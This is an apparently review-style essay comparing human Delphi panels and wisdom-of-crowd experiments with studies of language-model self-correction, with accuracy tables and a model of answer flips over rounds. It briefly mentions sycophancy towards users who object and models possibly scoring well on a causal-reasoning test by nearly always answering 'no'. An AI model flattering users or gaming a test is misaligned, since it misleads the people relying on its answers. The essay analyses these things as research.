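Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the effect of seeing other people's estimates (*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 2011). In 12 groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered six questions about Switzerland, such as how many murders took place there in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average on two of the questions, everyone's estimates on another two, and nothing new on the last two, as a control for the effect of reflection alone.

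When the students saw other estimates, their own became much more alike, but the group's collective estimate did not become correspondingly more accurate. The students also became more confident. *Group Confidence Pressures in Iterative Decisions* had earlier found a similar mismatch among 324 students, who worked on four problems in groups of 3, 7 or 11 over three trials. Averages of separate individual estimates were somewhat more accurate than the answers of groups that exchanged feedback, yet everyone became more confident.

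Lorenz and colleagues pointed out another problem for anyone who consults a group. If five experts first estimate the world population at between 4.5 and 8 billion, their range includes the true figure of 6.1 billion. If their estimates then converge to between 5.2 and 5.8 billion, the range no longer includes it, and the person reading the estimates sees only that the experts nearly agree.

The experiment was small for the conclusion many readers drew from it. With 12 groups and two questions per condition, each condition produced only 24 sets of group estimates. That could easily have been too few to detect a modest gain in accuracy, though it was enough to detect the large fall in diversity.

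In *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014) suspected that the students in Zurich had needed reasons as well as numbers, or an incentive to help one another. They let groups of 8 to 10 students discuss each of 16 questions for 90 seconds in an online chat. The students' second estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 questions, whether they were paid for their own accuracy or the group's. Students who answered twice on their own did not improve significantly on any question. When asked for the population of London in 2010 (about 7.8 million), students had a median error of 4.8 million, which fell to 2.2 million after discussion but did not change without it.

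Discussion also reduced the spread of the estimates on at least 13 of the 16 questions, so here agreement and accuracy rose together. But this accuracy is that of individual students, which can improve even when the group's answer does not. Lorenz and colleagues focused on the group's error, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) gave a more direct reply in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They put 1,360 people into online groups of 40. In most groups, members could see the average estimate of their contacts and revise their own twice. In some groups everyone had the same number of contacts, while in others one central person was connected to everybody else and so had far more influence. Where influence was equal, the group's average became more accurate even as the estimates became more alike. Where one person dominated,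 the group moved towards that person's estimate, and its error was more likely to grow.

The improvement came about because people with better first estimates changed them less, as Dalkey had seen in his holdouts. Lorenz's students also had equal influence when they all saw the same average, so network shape cannot explain why their groups failed to improve. Becker and colleagues had far more participants, which may have made a moderate gain easier to detect.

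However, accurate people sometimes abandon their better estimates. *Improving deliberation*, an online chapter on group decisions, describes an experiment by Janet Sniezek in which some groups chose their best member to answer for them. The groups chose fairly well, but after the discussion these members moved their estimates towards the group's average. Every such change made the estimate worse, and their final estimates had 8.5% more error than their first ones. Sniezek warned against generalising from small groups of undergraduates. Still, her result is evidence against the idea that social influence reliably favours the people who know most.

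### Language models without outside feedback

A model that revises alone has no majority to follow, so testing one shows whether a request to reconsider is enough to change its answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2023. The table gives their results for two OpenAI models on school mathematics, multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and questions that require combining several facts. For the results in the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the revision as soon as the answer was right.

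| Accuracy (%) | First answer | After two rounds | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, combining facts | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, combining facts | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

Without the key, accuracy fell in all six rows. Some of the losses are too small to mean much. GPT-4 answered only 200 of the everyday-knowledge questions, for example, so its fall from 82% to 80% is four answers. The fall in GPT-3.5's everyday knowledge is another matter. Huang and colleagues suggested that the wrong options in these questions often look plausible, and that a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. More neutral requests did not remove the losses. The model seems to have treated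 the request as evidence against its answer, as a person might in conversation, although it followed every answer alike. (Sycophancy towards a user who objects is a related weakness.)

The last column shows why earlier studies had reported gains. Some of them had also used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Revision then ends as soon as an answer is right, so accuracy cannot fall, and even guessing can raise it. The everyday-knowledge questions had five options, so guessing among the remaining four, and then among the remaining three, would correct half of all wrong answers. GPT-3.5 corrected about 57% of them.

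Later work has mostly supported the central finding for models that revise on request. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 review by Kamoi and colleagues, found no convincing success from prompting alone, except on tasks where answers are unusually easy to check. Reliable external feedback did help. The losses that Rahmani, Wan and colleagues measured in 2026 extend the finding to newer models, though GPT-4o gained slightly.

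Training has done more than prompting to make revision improve accuracy. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a Google model for improving its answers on a second attempt. Before this training, a second attempt at competition mathematics problems lowered the model's accuracy from 52.6% to 41.4%. Afterwards, a second attempt raised it from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model had no outside help when revising, but its rewards during training depended on the correct answers.

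## The view that the result depends on what each round adds

The model that Kumar and colleagues trained lost accuracy on a second attempt before the training and gained accuracy after it. On the third view of revision, such results do not conflict, because whether another round helps depends on what information it supplies and whose answers change.

Suppose three panels each estimate that the world population in 2000 was about 5 billion. The first is only asked to answer again. The second is told that its median was 5 billion. The third is told its median and also reads a colleague's note that the population had already passed 5 billion in 1987. All three go through a revision round, but only the third panel gets a new reason to go above 5 billion.

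### What a median leaves out

*Delphi: A Reevaluation of Research and Theory* (Rowe, Wright and Bolger, 1991) made an early version of this argument, using two terms from research on groups. Process loss is the accuracy a group loses because of how its members interact, for example when a dominant member silences someone who knows better. Process gain is the accuracy a group adds by interacting, beyond what its members' separate judgments contain. The Delphi method aims to reduce process loss, but the paper concluded that the feedback panellists usually received also removed any opportunity for process gain, which offset the small benefit of reducing process loss.

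In a summary that gives only the median and quartiles, the answer from the expert who remembers the 1987 figure is just one of the higher estimates. Her colleagues cannot tell whether she knows something or has guessed.

Rowe, Wright and Bolger also defended Delphi against critics who dismissed it because laboratory results varied so much, arguing that laboratory panels differed from the original method. But those differences make the favourable laboratory results just as hard to generalise.

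The evidence on whether reasons work better than numbers is mixed. Gürçay and colleagues cite a 1974 experiment by Best in which a panel that received both was more accurate than one that received only statistics. Dalkey found no such advantage among his students. Gürçay and colleagues also report that *Judgment change during Delphi-like procedures* (Rowe, Wright and McColl, 2005) found better accuracy with feedback than without it, whether the feedback was statistics or arguments. Statistics alone can therefore improve accuracy, but a median helps only if the right people respond to it.

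### Who moves, and how far

Rowe and Wright first called for research on how individual panellists change their minds in their 1996 paper, *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*. They asked people to forecast economic and political events under procedures with different kinds of feedback, or none. They also recorded the forecasters' confidence and self-rated expertise to see whether these predicted accuracy and willingness to change.

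A simple model by Gürçay and colleagues shows why this matters. They assumed that people mix their first estimate with the group's median, and that more confident people give their own estimate more weight:

second estimate = (c / n) × first estimate + (1 − c / n) × group median

Here n is the size of the group, and c is the number of members a person thinks are less accurate than they are. Someone who thinks nobody is less accurate moves all the way to the median.

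In one example, a group of ten estimates the world population, which is about 6.1 billion. Their median estimate is 5 billion. One member answered 6 billion and another 3 billion. In the table, the confident one of the two believes they are more accurate than eight of the others, and the unsure one believes they are more accurate than only two.

| Estimates in billions | Member who said 6 | Member who said 3 | Mean of the two |
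|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Second round, if the member who said 6 is confident | 5.8 | 4.6 | 5.2 |
| Second round, if the member who said 3 is confident | 5.2 | 3.4 | 4.3 |

Both members see the same median in each case. Their average moves towards the truth if the confident member is the more accurate one, and away from it otherwise.

Confidence is therefore useful only if it reflects knowledge, and Dalkey's most confident students were no more accurate than the rest. Bolger and Wright (2011) reviewed social psychology research in *Improving the Delphi process* and warned that a panellist's confidence may reflect status instead of expertise. A senior expert who is sure of 3 billion would keep that estimate, and might draw colleagues towards it if they could see the confidence rating. Bolger and Wright also warned that consensus strongly influences a panel's final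 answer, making it less accurate when a minority has the better case.

The evidence is also mixed on whether less confident forecasters are more likely to change their minds. In 2011, Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood studied people forecasting Australian rules football, and asked in their title whether Delphi increases accuracy or "simply" induces consensus. Bolger and colleagues later summarised that study as supporting the link between low confidence and change, but their own 2023 experiment did not support it.

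### Virtuous opinion change

Bolger and colleagues call an opinion change virtuous if it makes a judgment more accurate. Bolger and Wright argued that a panel gains from opinion change only if members far from the truth change more than members close to it, and the changes generally go towards the truth. The organisers therefore have to encourage members to change their judgments and give them good clues to the truth. Bolger and Wright thought the best clues were the panellists' own detailed reasons.

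In studies where one person receives advice and then makes a decision, people usually give their own opinion too much weight. Bolger and Wright suggested that involving and motivating panellists more would reduce this bias. Sackman, by contrast, thought panellists give in to the median too easily, in which case encouragement may seem unnecessary. Both problems could occur on the same panel if people ignore a colleague's good argument but still drift towards the middle.

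Bolger and colleagues treated Delphi as one case of a general procedure in which an agent answers, receives information and may then revise. The agent is usually a person, but they allowed it to be a group or a chatbot. In their model, the chance that an answer changes depends on the individual, the situation, the method and the interactions among these. The interactions are a statistical version of the third view. For example, if reasons help experts but confuse beginners, an average over both groups is a poor predictor of the next panel's results.

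They tested part of this model in an experiment with 252 people. The ten forecasts were about the coming month and included whether a category 5 hurricane would hit the US mainland and whether the British prime minister, Theresa May, would face a vote of no confidence. The researchers built a simulated panel around each participant, using answers and reasons from 30 people in an earlier round of data collection, so the participants did not meet or exchange messages. They calculated that comparing real panels of five and nine would need 840 people, whereas simulated panels would need about 120 for the main study.

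Participants rated their confidence before reading the other answers, which were always two to one against their own. The panels had 7, 10, 13, 16 or 19 members, including the participant. In some panels, everyone on the same side gave a version of the same argument, while in others each side had three different arguments. *Delphi with feedback of rationales*, a companion paper by Belton, Wright and colleagues about the same participants, gives examples of the arguments. On whether China and the United States would resume trade talks, one person answered yes because stock markets were falling and both countries needed the trade. Another answered no because President Trump was under pressure to keep jobs in America.

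Participants changed few answers. They changed fewer in panels of 10 than in panels of 7, but the number rose again in panels larger than 10. People who scored higher on a test of open-mindedness changed more answers. But none of open-mindedness, confidence, panel size or the variety of arguments predicted whether a participant's accuracy would improve.

Bolger and colleagues speculated that participants weighed the arguments in small panels, had too much to read in medium-sized ones, and followed the majority in the largest. The companion paper by Belton and colleagues gives this little support. They found no evidence of overload even in panels of 19, and participants rated the task about as demanding as people in other studies had rated video games.

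Good and bad changes roughly balanced, but there were fewer wrong answers to change. Most participants started out right on eight of the ten questions, and they were evenly split on the other two. If 65 of 100 answers start out right and five change in each direction, 14% of the wrong answers change but only 8% of the right ones. On most of the questions, good changes outnumbered bad ones, so wrong answers must have been more likely to change there. The majority's opposition cannot explain this difference, since every participant faced it equally. Some participants were probably responding to the reasons, or to well-founded doubts of their own.

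Because there were only ten questions, a single one offset much of these gains. When asked whether the Israeli army would kill more than ten Palestinians in the next month, far more people switched to the wrong answer than to the right one. Forecasts also make it hard to score reasoning, because unlikely events sometimes happen despite excellent arguments against them. The football study therefore compared its forecasters with expert pundits instead of match results. This removes some of the luck, but it measures agreement with pundits, who can also be wrong.

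### The same procedure with different questions

In the experiment described in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, people answered multiple-choice questions over several rounds and saw only a summary of the group's answers. They influenced one another considerably, even on questions of pure logic, which anyone could in principle have solved alone. The paper reports that the groups' final accuracy depended strongly on how "tricky" a question was, meaning how likely people were to answer it confidently but wrongly. On such questions, the people who are wrong see the least reason to change their answers because they are confident in them.

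The content of a summary matters as well. Barrios Cerrejón, Guilera Ferré and colleagues (2021) studied five Delphi panels with 628 mental health experts in all, who judged whether various categories were relevant. Agreement grew in the next round when the feedback showed that at least 75% of the panel considered a category relevant, but below 75%, opinions tended to move away from the group's. Simple conformity does not explain this, since a 60% majority should also attract people. The questions had no known right answers, so the study cannot show whether either movement was an improvement.

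*A randomized trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and Williamson, 2017) found no evidence that the strategies produced different results among panellists who largely agreed from the start. The third view would predict this, because people who already agree learn little from being told that they agree.

### Sorting the studies of language models

By 2024, some researchers had reported that language models could correct themselves and others that they could not. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, argued that many of these studies were answering different questions. They distinguished three:

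- Can a model improve its best first answer using only its own abilities?
- Can it improve its best first answer with outside information?
- Is the final answer better than other methods would produce?

Kamoi and colleagues use "the best first answer" to mean one the model produces with good instructions and all the information available during revision. Suppose a model answers from memory and then checks its answer with a search engine. If its accuracy rises, searching has helped, but the model might have done just as well by searching before it answered. Kamoi and colleagues call it unfair to compare the revised answer with the one from memory. They accept a before-and-after comparison when the model writes a program, runs it and then repairs it, because the model can't run the program before writing it.

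The same reasoning applies to human panels. If the organisers hand out a population report between rounds, the fair comparison is with a panel that reads the report before its first estimate.

Several well-known successes failed this test. One experiment with a method called RCI used the correct answers to decide which responses to revise. Kamoi and colleagues also criticised Self-Refine because its prompts for the first output contained weak or even wrong instructions, while its prompts for revision contained suitable ones. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the better instructions.

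Excluding such cases, prompting alone succeeded only on tasks with easily checked answers. A model asked to name politicians born in New York, for instance, can check each name separately. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty for models was producing reliable feedback, not using it. Few researchers had compared revision with collecting several answers and taking a vote, so it remained unclear whether revision was better.

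*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) examines intrinsic self-correction task by task, since it may work on some tasks and not on others. It points to tasks with explicit constraints, which a model can check its answer against. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports substantial gains both from models revising alone and from models using external feedback, with steadier results when they use feedback. The gains from revising alone are hard to reconcile with Kamoi's conclusion and with the losses that Rahmani, Wan and colleagues measured a few months later. As with the older successes, the significance of these gains depends largely on whether a better first prompt would have produced them too.

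Other recent results suggest that finding errors may not be the main difficulty. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors and a Claude model only 10.1%, yet Claude corrected a slightly larger share of its errors. A high detection rate alone isn't evidence of good judgment, because a model that objected to all its answers would detect every error. Claude probably corrected many errors without noticing them, by solving the problems again. Over several rounds, it corrected 60.8% of its errors, but that figure doesn't account for correct answers that it changed to wrong ones.

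### Where the three views disagree

The third view can explain almost any result after the fact, because whether a round succeeds can be taken as proof of whether it added enough. Bolger and colleagues come close to this reasoning when they suggest that more persuasive reasons might have changed more minds, although they already considered many of their reasons quite persuasive. The view is useful only if it can predict which rounds will help. Kamoi's rule about answers that are easy to check does this fairly well, since anyone can apply it before running an experiment, but "rich reasoning" is harder to recognise beforehand.

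The three views make different predictions about these questions:

- Do wrong answers change more readily than right ones? They should if revision corrects errors. If it mainly produces agreement, minority answers should give way whether they are right or wrong. On the third view, wrong answers change more readily only when the round helps to reveal what is wrong with them.
- Does a bare majority change as many answers as a good argument does? The agreement view expects it to, while the error-correction view expects arguments to matter more. The third view expects arguments to win when the reader is able to check them.
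- Does a debate do better than a vote among the same number of answers? It should if discussion brings out unused knowledge, but not if the members merely copy one another. The third view expects an advantage only when some members have information, or can spot mistakes, that others cannot.
- Is a group that agrees after several rounds more likely to be right than one that still disagrees? The error-correction view says yes. The agreement view says that the rounds make agreement less informative, and the third view says that it depends on why people changed their answers.

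## Do wrong answers change more readily than right ones?

A model that revises alone gets no information about which of its answers are wrong, so revision helps only if its wrong answers are less stable than its right ones. In *Confidence v.s. Critique*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this by splitting self-correction into two abilities. Confidence is the share of right answers that a model keeps when it answers again (100% minus the harm rate), and critique is the share of wrong answers that it corrects (the recovery rate).

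Eleven models answered the same questions twice, using school mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and test, the recovery rate (the share of wrong answers corrected) was higher than the harm rate (the share of right answers made wrong). The rates were equal in the other two, both from a small DeepSeek model. In mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 3.2% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell from 93.6% to 92.1% because it had so few wrong answers to correct. Accuracy rose in 24 of the 33 combinations and fell in 7.

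Wrong answers changed more readily than right ones, as the error-correction view predicts, but this supports the view less than it seems to.

### Solving the question again

Suppose a model solves every question a second time without using its first answer, and has an 80% chance of being right each time. It will correct 80% of its wrong answers and change 20% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its recovery rate is then four times its harm rate without it detecting any mistakes, and its accuracy stays at 80%. If its chance of being right is only 10%, it will correct 10% of its wrong answers and change 90% of its right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy will stay at 10%.

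We should expect any fairly accurate model that simply tries again to have a recovery rate above its harm rate. A better test is whether accuracy rises. Even if it does, the second attempt may just have been better, without the model having detected any error in the first.

The reversed pattern also occurs in practice. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five newer models on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially answered 11% correctly. On revision, it changed 77% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12% of its wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose to 13.5%. The other four models also lost a larger share of their right answers than they corrected of their wrong ones, and their accuracy rose slightly too. Many of the right answers were presumably lucky guesses, and a second guess would usually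 be wrong.

The results were quite different on satisfiability problems, in which a model must find true or false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check by putting them into the formula. Four of these models, and a newer version of the fifth (Google's Gemini Pro), corrected between 50% and 100% of their wrong answers and changed at most 6% of their right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without losing any right answers. If it had only been solving the problems again, it would probably have lost some. This is much better evidence that a model can recognise its own errors, at least when it has a way to check them.

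### Twenty-nine models on three tests

Zhang collected the largest set of before-and-after results, from 29 open-weight models. The tests were BoolQ, GSM8K (school mathematics), and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. Not every model took every test, so there are 82 settings, each consisting of one model on one test. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

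Zhang gives the full counts for six settings:

| Model and test | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 40 of 2,807 (1.4%) | 96 of 463 (20.7%) | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 44 of 1,049 (4.2%) | 130 of 270 (48.1%) | +6.5 |
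| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 50 of 1,496 (3.3%) | 301 of 750 (40.1%) | +11.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 49 of 1,441 (3.4%) | 213 of 805 (26.5%) | +7.3 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one's harm rate was more than three times the larger one's, but its accuracy rose 25.5 points because most of its first answers were wrong. The larger one started at 89.3% and lost accuracy. Most models started above 80% on BoolQ, which helps explain why losses were so common there. Losses were also common in Dalkey's most accurate groups. Twelve of the 20 losses on BoolQ were smaller than one percentage point. Devstral-2-123B had the largest, falling from 91.4% to 30.5%.

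Some of the large gains are less impressive than they look. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 21.7% with its first answers in Zhang's study, but 91.9% in the earlier study by Yang and colleagues. Differences in the prompts or in how much the models could write probably explain most of this gap. Llama-3.1-8B reached 43.0% after revision, while its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, scored 71.0% with its first answers in the earlier study. A better first prompt might therefore have raised scores more than revision did. Kamoi made the same objection to several earlier successes.

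Models may have improved on Corr2Cause by answering "no" more often, without reasoning any better about causes. Three models had exactly the same initial accuracy, 84.77%, probably because each answered "no" to every question. If so, a model can score well on this test by nearly always answering "no", which could explain why Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% on revision.

### How the request is worded

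Zhang also gave eleven models five requests to revise the same first answers on BoolQ. The neutral request was to double-check the answer and change it only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two others encouraged the model to keep its answer and two to switch, each in a milder and a stronger version. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. The more forceful requests to switch added more harmful flips than helpful ones, which is unsurprising because most first answers were right. Zhang did not repeat the experiment on the other two tests.

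Yang and colleagues had found a similar trade-off with Llama 3 8B. These are averages over their three tests, with the break-even accuracy that each pair of rates implies:

| Request | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 76% |
| Encouragement to trust right answers | 14.6% | 3.8% | 79% |
| Request to find errors | 48.7% | 32.2% | 60% |

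Asking the model to find errors made it correct more of them, but also more than tripled the harm rate. The model became more likely to change its answers in general. Worked examples also affected how likely it was to change both right and wrong answers. When more of the examples showed a right answer being kept, the model kept more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones.

Training could improve both rates at once. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on questions paired with an answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, with the right answer as the target. After this training, revision raised its accuracy on BoolQ from 62.4% to 74.0%. When the answers shown in training were all wrong, the model corrected 98.9% of its errors on BoolQ but also changed 98.7% of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had learned to reverse whatever answer it was shown. Judged by the recovery rate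 alone, this would have looked like almost perfect self-correction.

### Deciding when to revise

If some answers are more likely than others to benefit from revision, a model could revise only those. Zhang trained a small statistical model, called a gate, to select them. The gate uses features of the first response, such as the probabilities the language model gave to its own words, the response's length and whether the answer was in the right format. Zhang trained it on questions with known answers to predict which revisions would help and which would do harm. Because the gate runs before any revision, it also saves computation by skipping unnecessary ones.

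| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

The gate worked best in the first row, where it let through 276 helpful flips and 106 harmful ones and turned a loss of 8.5 points into a gain of 5.2. For Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all of the gain came from revision itself. In the last two rows, the gate blocked so many helpful revisions that revising everything would have been better.

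These are selected examples, and the typical benefit was small. The gate's median gain over the first answers was 0.5 points on BoolQ, 0.3 on Corr2Cause and 0.1 on GSM8K. Zhang also tried choosing one policy for each setting: keep every answer, revise every answer, or use the gate. In 10 of the 82 settings, the chosen policy was still less accurate than the first answers.

Zhang calls the gate results exploratory. For some settings, the surviving records do not show that the gate was trained and tested on separate questions, and any overlap would make the gate look more accurate than it is. The settings also differed in their prompts and length limits. Phi-4-reasoning-plus hit the length limit before it finished reasoning on about half of its first attempts at GSM8K, so some of its flips may have come from unfinished reasoning. Olmo-3-7B made no flips in a setting where the scoring rule kept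 the first answer unless the model explicitly changed it. The study included no commercial frontier models. A developer would also need labelled examples to train such a gate.

A gate might do better with signals from inside the model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that an internal confidence signal, separate from the probabilities of the words, predicted which errors a model could correct, whereas signals from the model's outward behaviour did not. The paper's explanation is that the process that selected an answer will favour that answer, so the model needs a separate assessment to conclude that it is wrong. Zhang's gate relied partly on word probabilities.

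### Do stronger models correct fewer of their errors?

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that the most accurate of three models corrected the smallest share of its errors, which it calls an accuracy-correction paradox. But that model, from DeepSeek, made only 30 errors on 500 mathematics problems, so its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%. The rates for the other two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, fall within that range.

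The paper's explanation is that strong models make deeper errors. It reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often came from misreading the problem or faulty logic. This is plausible, since a slip is easier to correct than a misunderstanding. But the models classified their own errors, and Claude had recognised only about a tenth of its errors. The models also had to locate their errors, and the paper concludes that giving them these locations as hints hurt all three. By its own counts, though, DeepSeek corrected 8 errors with a hint and 5 without.

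Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the paradox may occur mostly in mathematics. Their eleven models include four pairs of a weaker and a stronger model from the same series. In mathematics, the stronger model corrected a smaller share of its errors in three of the four pairs. On the other two tests, it corrected a larger share in six of eight comparisons. So a stronger model does not always correct a smaller share of its errors, though it always has more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

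### What happens over many rounds

Suppose the recovery rate r and the harm rate h stay the same in every round, and let a(t) be the accuracy after round t. The next round keeps a share 1 − h of the right answers and corrects a share r of the wrong ones:

a(t + 1) = a(t) × (1 − h) + (1 − a(t)) × r

Accuracy stops changing when the gains equal the losses, that is, when (1 − a) × r = a × h. Solving for a gives the limit

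L = r / (r + h)

This is the same as the break-even accuracy for a single round. Subtracting L from both sides of the first equation gives

a(t + 1) − L = (1 − r − h) × (a(t) − L)

Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − r − h. As long as r + h is less than 1, accuracy falls towards the limit if it starts above it and rises towards it if it starts below. The limit itself doesn't depend on the starting accuracy.

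On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers (r) and changed 5.4% of its right answers to wrong ones (h). If those rates stayed constant, its accuracy would approach 0.350 / 0.404, or about 86.6%. The model started at 89.3%, and Zhang measured 88.2% after one round. At constant rates, accuracy would fall to 87.6% after two rounds and 87.2% after three. A model with the same rates that started at 50% would gain almost 15 points in its first round and approach the same 86.6%.

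Even at the limit, where accuracy stays constant, about 4.7% of all answers would turn wrong in every round and another 4.7% would turn right. Stable accuracy over several rounds therefore doesn't show that individual answers have stopped changing.

In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng turn the break-even condition into a stopping rule, under which the model revises again only while accuracy is below the limit. If the rates are constant, a developer would need to measure only one round, because later rounds will keep helping, by less and less, if the first one helps, and will keep doing harm if it does harm.

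### Are the rates really constant?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* by measuring both rates in a single round and using them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy across a range of models and tests. For Llama 3 8B, the two rates barely changed from round to round. The researchers varied its initial accuracy from 0% to 100%, in steps of 20%, by choosing which first answers to show it, and it always ended at about the same accuracy. When they asked "Are you sure?" in mathematics, its accuracy fell towards a lower limit, as the formula predicts for a request that raises the harm rate.

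However, their procedure made constant rates more likely. In each round the model received only its latest answer, so the third request looked just like the first. In an ordinary conversation, the model's input would also include the two earlier challenges.

Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, kept the earlier answers in view over five rounds. They gave six models the same questions in two forms, once with a free answer and once as multiple choice. One test asked whom a pronoun refers to, and the other asked questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the average accuracies of the six models with the simplest prompt:

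| Accuracy (%) | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns, free answer | 21.3 | 22.2 | 23.3 | 22.5 | 22.8 | 21.7 |
| Pronouns, multiple choice | 36.5 | 35.3 | 38.2 | 37.4 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
| Misconceptions, free answer | 73.3 | 71.6 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 72.5 | 72.6 |
| Misconceptions, multiple choice | 57.5 | 59.5 | 61.2 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 61.9 |

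Rahmani and colleagues report that the models flipped often when giving free answers. These flips were mostly helpful at first and more often harmful later, as the answers drifted away from the question. With multiple choice, the models seldom flipped, so they kept their right answers but rarely corrected wrong ones. The averages in the table fit this account only loosely. Free answers about misconceptions got worse in the first round, when they should have improved most, and the multiple-choice version had the largest gain of all.

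The averages also hide large differences between models. On free-response questions about misconceptions, Qwen2.5-3B's score fell from 81% to 68% over the five rounds, while a small DeepSeek model's rose from 73% to 79%. Each question made up about one point of a model's score, so much of the movement between rounds is probably noise. Multiple-choice scores are not always stable either. GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the multiple-choice questions that Huang and colleagues gave it in 2023. They had told it to find problems with its answer, while Rahmani and colleagues only asked the models to review their earlier responses.

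*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports clearer evidence that the rate of harmful flips is not constant across rounds. A model judges its own answer and tries again only if it judges the answer wrong. Over the rounds, the models flagged more of their wrong answers but recognised fewer of their right ones. By the end, the share of initially right answers they had made wrong was larger than the share of initially wrong answers they had corrected. Taking several judgments and requiring a majority, or all of them, to agree reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

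The recovery rate can change as well, because models tend to correct the easiest errors first. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 errors are slips, which it corrects 60% of the time in each round, and the other 50 are misunderstandings, which it never corrects. In the first round it corrects 30 errors, or 30%. That leaves 20 slips and 50 misunderstandings, so in the second round it corrects 12 of 70, or 17%. The overall rate nearly halves even though the chance of correcting each kind of error stays the same.

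*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* has results that can be compared with this. It gave the models up to three rounds of reflection on their wrong answers. If each round corrected the same share of the remaining errors as a single attempt had, and corrected answers stayed corrected, three rounds would produce the figures in the middle column:

| Errors corrected (%) | One attempt | Three rounds, at a constant rate | Three rounds, measured |
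|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 26.8 | 61 | 67.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 29.1 | 64 | 60.8 |
| DeepSeek | 16.7 | 42 | 20.0 |

A constant correction rate roughly fits the two weaker models, which repeated reflection helped about as much as repeated independent attempts would have. DeepSeek corrected only 6 of its 30 errors instead of the expected 12 or 13, and made no further progress after the first round. This is the pattern we would expect if most of its errors were misunderstandings. The comparison is rough because the repeated rounds used a different procedure from the single attempt. The figures also leave out changes from right to wrong, since the experiment revised only wrong answers.

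*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* similarly found that when GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly repaired their own programs, whether a model recovered from a failure depended overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich also found that the rates varied with the difficulty of arithmetic problems. When he predicted accuracy on problems of one difficulty, he was off by 7.1 points on average using a single pair of rates, and by 3.8 points using separate rates for each difficulty.

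The limit of 86.6% for Llama-3.1-70B is therefore only a projection, since Zhang measured a single round. If the model changed a larger share of its right answers in later rounds, its accuracy would end up lower. If it mostly lost its least stable right answers in the first round, later rounds would change fewer right answers than the formula predicts.

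## Do models change their answers because of evidence or because of pressure?

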